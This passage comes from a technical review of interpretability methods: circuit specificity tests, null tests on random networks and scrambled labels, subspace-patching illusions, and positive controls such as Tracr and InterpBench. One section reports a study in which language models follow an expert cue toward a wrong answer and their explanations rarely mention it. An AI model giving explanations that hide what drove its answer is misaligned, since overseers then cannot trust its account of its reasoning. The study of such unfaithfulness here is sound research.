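For each example, Li and Subramani selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of the examples. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks and another from individual MLP neurons, and tested both sets on held-out examples.

The random comparison was a *capacity-conserved control*, a random set with the same number of each type of component as the circuit. Matching the types matters because an MLP block does much more of the model's computation than one attention head, so a random set made up mostly of heads would be too weak a comparison.

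| Circuit units and method | Necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

These are averages over models and tasks. As in the invented example, the EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks do far more harm than random sets, but no more than other tasks' circuits do. The RelP circuits do barely more harm than the random sets. Their average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, whose gaps are 13.1 and 13.7 points. The gaps in the other three models are between −1.0 and 1.1. The two methods often chose quite different components, so the lack of specificity in those three models isn't an artifact of one method.

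Some tasks could hardly have shown a gap. In one test, Gemma 2 2B got 51% of the true-or-false problems right, no better than guessing. On IOI, its circuits had almost no necessity at any level of detail. But neuron circuits still averaged gaps of 27 to 29 points on the same six tasks, so weak tasks can't explain the near-zero gaps for heads and MLP blocks.

The neuron circuits were fairly specific to their task, but they left out most of what the model appears to use on any given example. Li and Subramani measured *reuse*, the size of a task's circuit as a share of the size of a single example's list. Median reuse under EAP-IG was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks but only 3.9% for neurons. Most of the neurons that scored highly on one addition problem scored highly on fewer than half of the others.

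The overlap between circuits fits these results. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. For EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks in the Gemma models, it ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the logic and IOI circuits were identical. Ablating either of these two is the same intervention, so comparing them can't show any difference. Neuron circuits overlapped by 0.19 at most, apart from those for the two sets of science questions, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

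Much of the overlap was unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and nearly all of the 24 highest-scoring components on an addition problem were MLP blocks. Any two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22 of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contained all 28 MLP blocks.

This also makes the necessity scores harder to trust. A control with as many MLP blocks as these circuits would have to remove most or all of the same blocks. If Li and Subramani filled the shortfall with attention heads, the control was too mild and the necessity score too high. They don't explain what they did in these cases. The problem doesn't affect the specificity gap, which doesn't depend on the random control.

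Li and Subramani repeated the comparison with mean ablation, replacing each activation with its average over the target task's corrupted prompts instead of with zero. For heads and MLP blocks, the average gap rose to 1.6 points with EAP-IG and 6.9 with RelP. For neurons, it rose to 36.1 and 30.7 points, respectively. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks with either method. The gaps were therefore still much larger for neurons than for heads and MLP blocks, and the necessity of the EAP-IG circuits remained high. Some individual figures were less stable, such as the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits in the two Llama models, which fell from 0.48 and 0.49 to 0.39 and 0.36.

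### Keeping one task's circuit and running another task

The opposite test keeps a circuit and ablates the rest of the model. *Cross-task faithfulness* is the faithfulness of task B's circuit when the model performs task A. Kisako and colleagues compute it for each pair of clean and corrupted prompts for task A and average the results:

$$F(A,B) = \text{mean}\left[\frac{m_{A \leftarrow B} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}\right]$$

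Here *m* is a score such as the logit difference. For *m*<sub>A←B</sub>, the connections in task B's circuit take their values from the clean prompt, and all other connections take theirs from the corrupted one. Both prompts come from task A, so only the list of connections comes from task B.

The faithfulness score can be misleading if the clean and corrupted prompts give similar results. If their logit differences are only 0.1 apart, a circuit that moves the logit difference by 0.2 gets a faithfulness of 2. Kisako and colleagues therefore recommend checking the raw scores before interpreting a high faithfulness as transfer between tasks.

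On this test, circuits look much more specific. Hanna and colleagues found cross-task faithfulness near zero for most pairs of tasks. The exceptions were pairs of closely related tasks, such as naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital. Kisako and colleagues tested ten tasks on five models and found that language and arithmetic circuits were largely separate. Writing numbers as words or as digits made little difference to the arithmetic circuits, but asking the model to spell out an expression instead of calculating it produced a different circuit.

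These findings are compatible with the near-zero gaps of Li and Subramani. Suppose IOI needs components 1 and 2, while addition needs components 1 and 3. Ablating the IOI circuit, {1, 2}, breaks both tasks because both need component 1. Keeping only {1, 2} preserves IOI but not addition, which also needs component 3. For the same circuits, the first test gives a specificity gap near zero and the second gives a cross-task faithfulness near zero.

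An earlier version of Li and Subramani's study, which used plain edge attribution patching, found something similar for addition in Llama-3.2-3B. Ablating the components that the addition circuit shared with another task's circuit cut addition accuracy by about 97% and accuracy on other tasks by about 38%. Ablating the components found only in the addition circuit lowered addition accuracy by about 83 points and accuracy on the other tasks by about 18. So part of the circuit was fairly specific to addition, which ablating the whole circuit had hidden. The contrast was much smaller for the hard science questions.

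Cross-task tests can also reveal that one circuit covers two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits from single tasks with circuits from an equal mix of two tasks. In GPT-2, the circuit for completing sequences had a faithfulness of −0.47 on IOI, while the circuit from mixed data scored 0.63 on both tasks. Someone who saw only the 0.63 could conclude that the model handles both tasks the same way. The remedy is to split the data by suspected mechanism, find a circuit for each part, and test each circuit on the other part.

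Measuring how many components two circuits share can't replace testing them on each other's tasks. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found circuits for simple string operations. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting shared more components than most pairs did, but they performed worse on each other's tasks than other circuits did.

### Why ablating one circuit can damage every task

A near-zero specificity gap has at least three possible explanations, and they have very different consequences for the original claim.

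The shared components may be real parts of each mechanism. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task about the colours of objects in GPT-2 Medium and found that the model used largely the same heads for both. The inhibition heads, which help the model ignore the wrong name in IOI, were also active in the colour task but sent a noisy signal. When the researchers made these heads behave as they do in IOI, accuracy on the colour task rose sharply and the later heads changed as the explanation predicted. General damage would be very unlikely to do this. If models reuse parts like this, a low gap reflects that reuse and doesn't mean the circuit is wrong.

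Another possibility is that the units are too coarse. One MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and separate groups of them could serve addition and IOI. The larger gaps for neurons support this, as does a test on Gemma 2 2B that used *sparse autoencoders*. These are networks trained to re-express activations as combinations of a few active features. Circuits made of these features had an average gap of 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and MLP blocks.

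But changing the units also changed how much of the model the ablation removed, so general damage is a third possible explanation. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit contained 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, or less than 1%. Ablating the circuits of heads and MLP blocks removed most of the MLP blocks. If ablating either of two circuits reduces the model to guessing, the gap will be zero whatever the circuits do. Mean ablation doesn't solve this problem, because a block fixed at its average no longer responds to the prompt.

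The size of the ablation seems to matter. When Li and Subramani raised the share of neurons taken from each example from 10% to 30%, the average gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. When they lowered the share of heads and MLP blocks to 1%, the addition circuit became specific in most models. Coarse units are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Activation patching within each task could help separate the three. The researcher picks an MLP block that belongs to both the addition circuit and the IOI circuit. While the model works on one addition problem, the researcher replaces the block's activation with the one from another addition problem, then does the same with two IOI prompts. Unlike zeroing, this gives later layers the kind of activation they normally receive. The researcher then repeats the patch on small groups of neurons within the block.

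| Explanation | Patching the whole block | Patching groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks use the same mechanism | Answers shift towards those of the other prompt on both tasks | The same neurons shift the answers on both tasks |
| The unit is too coarse | Answers shift on both tasks | Different neurons shift the answers on each task |
| Ablation causes general damage | Answers hardly change | Answers hardly change |

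Real results may be less clear, because a block that only helps to identify the words in the prompt would also shift the answers on both tasks. Such a block would be a real but rather uninformative part of each mechanism. Li and Subramani found one head in Llama-3.2-3B that might be similarly general. It belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and from the end of the prompt, 34% of its attention went to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI.

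A large specificity gap can also mislead. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated a simple processor and removed its transistors one at a time to see which video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, and removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Some transistors stopped only one game, but Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. Likewise, a head that matters for only one of six tasks may perform a general operation that the other five do not use.

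## Null tests on random networks and scrambled labels

A null test checks the procedure used to find a mechanism, whereas placebo interventions and off-target tasks test the mechanism itself. The researcher runs the whole procedure, including any search for the best heads, layers or directions, on a null system, where the claimed mechanism cannot exist. If the procedure still returns a convincing explanation, a similar explanation of the real model is weak evidence for the mechanism.

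### A dead salmon and a random network

A well-known null test comes from neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found small regions of the brain, called voxels, whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. It tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

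*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. The randomized network had learned nothing, so it couldn't contain a mechanism for judging sentiment. The study gave it 300 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the label. Some correlations reached *p* < 0.05. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations, also did better than guessing on sentences left out of its training.

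Like the salmon's voxels, the correlations should disappear after a correction for multiple tests. But the probe probably succeeds because a random network, unlike the salmon, still processes its input. Two reviews that contain the word "terrible" will produce somewhat similar activations even with random weights, so a probe can learn to recognise the word. The probe's accuracy is real, but it isn't evidence that the network computes sentiment.

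### Testing against many random networks

To allow for this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares the trained model with many random ones instead of with guessing:

1. Choose a score, such as the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Apply the method to the trained model and record the score.
3. Create *B* networks with the same architecture and random weights, and apply the method to each from scratch.
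4. Count how many of them score at least as high as the trained model, and compute the same Monte Carlo p-value as for random sets of heads.

Unlike a comparison with random heads, a test on random networks can correct for the search for the best result. A researcher who reports the best score from 12 layers of the trained model should also take the best of 12 in each random network, so that the selection raises both scores equally.

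Random weights are a less useful baseline when the score depends on the model's own behaviour. A GPT-2 small with random weights would give every word roughly the same probability. Ablating any five of its heads would hardly lower the probability of the correct word, so almost any heads in the trained model would score higher than this baseline.

The study ran the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks:

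| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a film review | BERT | All layers far better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of a word | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia 160M | Far better | Final layers significantly better |

On the sentiment task, a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have concluded that every layer of BERT represents sentiment. The lack of a significant difference between the trained and random networks doesn't establish that they are equal, though, and the trained model's advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

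For the place names, the random networks kept Pythia's trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone let the probe explain about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, but even a small gain can be many standard deviations when the random networks' scores vary little. The study describes the improvement as slight, so much of what the probe could read about location was already in the embeddings.

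### Saliency maps and control tasks

Researchers were using null tests in interpretability well before the salmon comparison. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that an image classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones and found that the maps from some popular methods hardly changed. A map that stays the same whatever the network has learned can't explain what it learned, and may show little more than the edges in the image.

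Hewitt and Liang scrambled the labels instead of the weights in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their *control task* gives each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "run" always as an adjective. The labels follow no rule of language, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang then compute the probe's *selectivity*:

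$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose two probes both predict parts of speech with 97% accuracy, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other 92%. Their selectivities are 27 and 5 points. The second probe is good at memorising arbitrary labels, so its 97% is weaker evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

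Probes are trained to predict labels that the researcher supplies. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few active features, are trained without labels, so it is harder to know whether their features are meaningful. Researchers often judge the features with *automated interpretability*, in which a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other text, and the feature's score depends on how accurate the predictions are.

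Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the normal trained model;
- the model at the start of training;
- a model whose weights were all random, but with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix;
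- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of a token's embedding every time the token occurred.

The last version was a negative control for the scoring. The noise carried no consistent information about the text, so the resulting features should have been impossible to describe. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. Llama then judged whether marked tokens in a passage activated the feature.

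In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the scores for the noise version were close to chance. The scores therefore reflected structure in the text, but they were poor evidence that the model had learned anything. Training made a clearer difference in the smallest models. The quality of the autoencoder also had little effect on the scores. On Pythia 1B, very small autoencoders scored about as well as large ones, even though they reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

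The features themselves did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one spread its activity over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, over the passages that activate it most. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

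In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. For example, a feature in layer 12 of the untrained Pythia 6.9B responded to "trainers" in passages about tennis clubs, medical training equipment and sports shoes. Such a feature is easy to describe and earns a high score. In the trained model, entropy rose with depth, and some features had both high entropy and accurate descriptions. The noise version also had high entropy, but its descriptions were poor, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract.

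### Causal abstraction on random networks

A method that intervenes on the network might be less likely to mislead researchers than probes and autoencoders, which only read activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this for *causal abstraction*, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm for the task and checks whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network's activations.

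Their algorithm for IOI has a single variable, the order of the names. The answer is the second name in "Mary and John … Mary gave it to" and the first name in "Mary and John … John gave it to". To test whether a layer of the network contains this variable, the researcher runs the network on two prompts and uses an *alignment map* to convert the layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. The researcher copies those coordinates from one prompt to the other, converts the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the network's answer then matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

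The researcher finds the map by *distributed alignment search*, which trains it to make the network match the algorithm as often as possible. Usually the map can only rotate the activations. Sutter and colleagues also tried a more flexible map, a reversible neural network with up to eight layers for IOI. With it, they reached 100% accuracy on IOI in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI only around training step 3,000, but the eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every checkpoint they tested, including the earlier ones. They also tested a small random network on a different task, which asks whether two pairs of vectors are both matching pairs or both mismatched pairs. Their most complex map exceeded 80% on this task, where guessing would give about 50%.

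Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network. The proof relies mainly on two of these assumptions: every input produces a different activation in each layer, and every possible answer can be produced by some activation in that layer. The map can then recover the inputs from the activations and write an activation that gives the desired answer. The theorem also assumes that the network can solve the task, which a random network can't. The 100% for random networks is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't cover.

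Two further checks helped to expose the problem. Linear maps came close to 100% accuracy only in the fully trained model, and during training their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. The non-linear map did badly when the test prompts contained names absent from its training data. Testing on new prompts had not been enough because those prompts reused names from the training data.

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. A linear map would also miss any variable that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case how flexible a map should be.

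### An effect at a site the model does not use

Even a search for a single direction in a trained model can succeed in the wrong place. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for *subspace patching*, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction:

$$h' = h + \big[(h_{\text{source}} - h) \cdot v\big]\,v$$

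Here *h* is the original activation, *h*<sub>source</sub> is the activation from the other prompt, and *v* is a direction of length 1.

Their simplest example is a network that returns its input. It computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), from an input *x* and outputs twice the second plus the third. The first value carries the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so the input reaches the output only through the third.

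If the original input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between the first and second values, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value gives the same output, but this patch leaves the third value unchanged. Instead, it uses the difference between the inputs' first values to change the second value, which normally stays at zero.

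Each MLP block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values and then reduces them to 768 with a matrix. A search for a direction in the hidden space can therefore use at least 2,304 dimensions in which changes never reach the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues searched the layer 8 MLP for a direction that encodes the order of the names in the IOI task. That layer lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from its MLP.

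The patches came from prompts with the names in the opposite order, and aimed to make the model prefer the wrong name:

| What they patched | Share of logit difference lost | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

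Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction within an activation removed nearly half of the logit difference, even though patching the whole activation slightly raised it. Most of the single direction's effect disappeared when they removed the part of it that cannot influence the model's output. They call the result an illusion because the patch creates a signal that the layer does not normally produce.

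Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that directions like this one are a normal part of how networks represent information, since natural activations usually vary in some dimensions that later parts of the network ignore.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects good directions. In the three-value network, the third hidden value is clearly the one that matters. Removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of exactly 5, so the third value passes the check, although Wu and colleagues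 expect rescaling to make the discrepancy larger. The misleading direction passes too, because this network has only one output and what remains of that direction points the same way. The example is too small for the check to separate good directions from bad ones, so it can't settle whether the check works in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, while the model gets 91.6% of IOI prompts right. They interpret this as a search that failed to find anything, and report about 85% for their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

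The −8% from patching the whole layer seems to be better evidence of what the model normally uses than either argument. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge one other possible explanation for it, which they think is unlikely. The MLP could contain two real signals about name order that cancel each other out, and patching a single direction would change only one of them.

### Scrambling only the variable being tested

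A random network removes everything the model learned, which makes it a blunt comparison for a claim about one variable. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposes a *variable-specific null* instead. The researcher keeps the trained model and repeats the same fitting procedure at the same site, but scrambles the labels of the variable. The evidence is the difference between the two effects:

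$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Here Δ(*I*<sub>C</sub>) is the effect of intervening on the direction fitted to the variable *C*, and Δ(*I*<sub>0</sub>) is the effect of intervening on the direction fitted to scrambled labels. The shuffled steering vectors described earlier apply the same idea to a difference in means.

Eftekharizadeh studied whether a language model that explains its own answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned it. To find out whether the cue still influenced the explanation internally, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that encoded which option the cue had named, then intervened on them while the model explained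 its answer.

In the strongest case, the fitted direction recovered the cue accurately (*R*² = 0.95). Intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry, and the interval for the difference excluded zero with all three random seeds. However, a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect, so the comparison with a random direction was not enough to show that the explanation depends on the cue. Eftekharizadeh concluded only that the experiment had not established a causal role for the cue. The explanation could still depend on it through another direction or another part of the model.

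The study also measured how much each intervention changed the activations. Two directions of length 1 can produce changes of very different sizes, because the size also depends on how much the activations differ along each direction. In the strongest case, the scrambled direction changed the activations about as much as the real one, so the comparison was fair. A fourth model passed its control on one measure, but the real and null interventions differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret.

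### Is a positive result on a random network an error?

The main objection to null tests on random networks is that such networks are not empty. Heap and colleagues point out that an autoencoder trained on one may be describing something real, namely structure in the text that random layers preserve. Suppose an activation *x* is a combination of a few active features, *x* = *Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

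$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The random layer changes the features' directions, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder can find them after the layer as well as before it.

Random layers may even add structure of this kind. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and Gaussian noise through a small random MLP, and in both cases an autoencoder could reconstruct the output with fewer active features than the input. They don't know whether the result in random transformers comes more from structure the layers preserve or from structure they add.

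A positive result on a random network means that the finding doesn't depend on training, not that it is false. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the layers of BERT that failed to beat the random networks still contain part-of-speech information, most likely because the tokens themselves supply much of it.

Equal scores can also come from different mechanisms. A trained model might combine "not" and "good" correctly while a random one only preserves which words occurred, and a probe on either could classify most film reviews correctly. Pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order but different sentiment would distinguish the models better than more reviews would.

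A score well above those of random networks shows only that training made the information easier to read from the activations, as it did for the locations of places in Pythia's final layers. To find out whether Pythia uses those locations, a researcher would have to change them in the activations and see whether its answers about places change too.

### Choosing a null

Which null to use depends on what the researcher wants to rule out.

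| Null | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers above | Embeddings | Was the result already in the embeddings? |
| One block randomised | The rest of the trained model | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Activations rotated at random | All the information in the activations | Is the result specific to these neurons? |
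| Labels permuted across examples | The trained model and its activations | Could the method fit any labels this well? |
| Earlier training checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Did the result appear only later in training? |
| Variable's labels scrambled and the intervention refitted | The trained model, the site and the fitting procedure | Does the effect depend on this variable? |

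A probe can pass a permuted-label test and fail a random-network test. A sentiment probe on a randomly initialized BERT would outperform one trained on permuted labels, because the words in a review predict its label, but it would not outperform probes on other randomly initialized BERTs. The permuted-label test checks whether the activations contain information about sentiment, and the random-network test checks whether training put it there.

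Some null tests are uninformative for some methods. For example, a linear probe can undo a rotation of the activations, so its accuracy stays about the same. Rotated activations are a useful null for a claim that particular neurons encode sentiment, but not for a claim that a linear probe can find sentiment.

How a researcher randomises the weights also matters. Heap and colleagues found that models whose random weights matched the trained weights in mean and variance resembled the trained model more closely than the model at the start of training did. They suspect this is because weights can grow or shrink a lot during training, which changes the size of the activations in later layers. A researcher who compared the trained model only with the starting model might have attributed some of the difference between them to learned features.

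## Positive controls: checking that the method can find a known mechanism

A method that never reports a mechanism would pass every negative control, such as a random network or scrambled labels, but it would also miss a known mechanism like the IOI circuit. Negative controls can't distinguish this method from a careful one, so researchers also need positive controls, which are cases where the mechanism or effect certainly exists.

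Individual negative results have the same weakness. If ablating a head leaves the logit difference unchanged, the head may play no part in the task, or the test may be unable to detect its role.

### Sensitivity

Positive controls estimate a test's *sensitivity*, the share of real effects that it detects. Null tests estimate its *false positive rate*, the share of cases with no effect in which it still gives a positive result.

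Suppose that 24 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads take part in some behaviour and 120 do not. Three hypothetical tests might classify the heads like this:

| Test | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Real heads found | False alarms | Real heads among those ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.75 | 0.05 | 18 | 6 | 6 of 120 (5%) |
| Weak | 0.25 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 | 18 of 132 (14%) |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 of 144 (17%) |

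The good and weak tests would do equally well on negative controls, but their negative results are worth very different amounts. Before any test, a head has a 17% chance of taking part. A negative result from the good test lowers that to 5%, while one from the weak test lowers it only to 14%. In general, a negative result multiplies the odds that the effect exists by

$$\frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{1 - \text{false positive rate}}$$

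which is 0.26 for the good test and 0.79 for the weak one.

A few positive controls give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. A test with a sensitivity of 0.55 would detect all five of five known effects about one time in 20.

### Models built around a known mechanism

Researchers rarely know the full mechanism behind anything a language model does, so most positive controls use a model built to have a known mechanism. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations roughly correspond to attention heads and MLP blocks.

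One of their programs computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The first step marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, and Tracr turns this into an MLP block. The second step averages the marks up to the current position, which becomes an attention head. The compiled model has two attention layers and two MLP blocks, but the first attention layer and the last MLP block do nothing. A circuit-finding method should therefore return the first MLP block and the second attention layer. (For some compiled models the correct answer also depends on the type of ablation, as the next section explains.)

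Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, while trained models probably reuse dimensions for several features. Tracr also leaves out layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream in most transformers. RASP programs return definite answers and can't raise or lower the probabilities of different tokens, so a compiled model could not contain anything like the Negative Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit. A method might succeed only because of this tidiness. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

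They also tried to make the models more realistic by training them to work with a smaller residual stream. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The compressed model seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version used a separate dimension for each position. Compression made the model more realistic, but the program no longer described exactly how it worked.

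In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train ordinary-looking transformers to contain a chosen circuit that implements a known program. As in causal abstraction, they replace a variable's value on one prompt with its value from another, in both the program and the network, and train the network to match the program's answer.

That isn't enough, because this training never intervenes on components outside the intended circuit. Those components can take over part of the computation while the network still gets every answer right. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second loss:

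$$\sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{output on } b \text{ with } V \text{ taken from } s\big)$$

Here *b* and *s* are two prompts, *y*<sub>b</sub> is the right answer for *b*, and *V* is a component outside the circuit. The loss penalises the network whenever changing *V* makes the answer wrong. Training continued until the network met both conditions on every validation example.

Of the 86 resulting models, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their mean, only components in the circuits affected the output, but when they used zeros, some components outside the circuits did too. This could be because the second loss allows those components to contribute a constant, which zeroing would remove, but the circuits may also be slightly wrong.

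Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the models to compare five circuit-finding methods. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it ranks a random connection in the true circuit above a random connection outside it. ACDC, which patches connections and drops those with little effect, did better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components (*p* ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, based mainly on circuits worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but its integrated-gradients version did not differ significantly from ACDC.

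The models' gradients were very small, possibly because the networks were trained until they made no errors. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these models won't work on large language models either, but the small gradients are a reason to doubt that, because a method can fail a positive control due to how the test model was built. Success is also limited as evidence. Even the IOI model has only six layers with four heads each, and each of the 86 models performs a single task, so success doesn't show that a method can separate one mechanism from many others.

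A third option is to plant an effect in a real model. Several studies of image classifiers made the background of training pictures predict the label, so that the classifier would learn to use the background. The researcher then knows what the classifier relies on, but not which components detect it. Xu's inserted codewords had the same limitation, since training taught the model to recall them without determining which heads would do it.

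A researcher can also skip the training and intervene on a direction chosen for its effect on the output. The gradient of a token's logit gives the direction in which a small change to the activation raises that logit fastest. This keeps the network natural, but the researcher knows only the direction's effect, with no known mechanism leading up to it. The model may hardly use that direction on ordinary text.

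### Formal tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed what appears to be the first set of formal statistical tests for circuits. Wang and colleagues had already proposed criteria for a good circuit, but without a reference distribution that would show how unusual a given score was. Shi and colleagues ask whether a circuit preserves the model's performance, whether it contains everything the task needs, and whether it has unnecessary parts. They turned each question into a strict test:

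- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other about equally often. With the tolerance they used, the circuit has to win on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
- *Independence.* After ablation of the circuit, the scores of the remaining model should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. If the rest of the model still does better on the prompts that the full model finds easy, some of the mechanism lies outside the circuit.
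- *Minimality.* Removing any connection should change the circuit's score more than removing a useless connection does.

The minimality test compares the connections in a circuit with useless ones. To create useless connections, Shi and colleagues add a random path from the network's input to its output. They then remove one of the new connections and record the change in score. They repeat this procedure 1,000 or 10,000 times. A connection in the circuit counts as necessary if removing it has a larger effect than at least 90% of these random removals, and the test corrects for the number of connections it checks.

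They also developed two more lenient tests, which compare the circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths until it reaches a chosen size. The sufficiency test checks whether the real circuit is more faithful than the random ones, and the partial necessity test checks whether ablating it does more damage than ablating a random one.

The tests covered two circuits compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained models. Among those four, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit fills in variable names in Python documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

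| Circuit | Model | Equivalence (share of prompts won) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" tokens | Compiled | Pass by construction | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled | Pass by construction | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Two-layer | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
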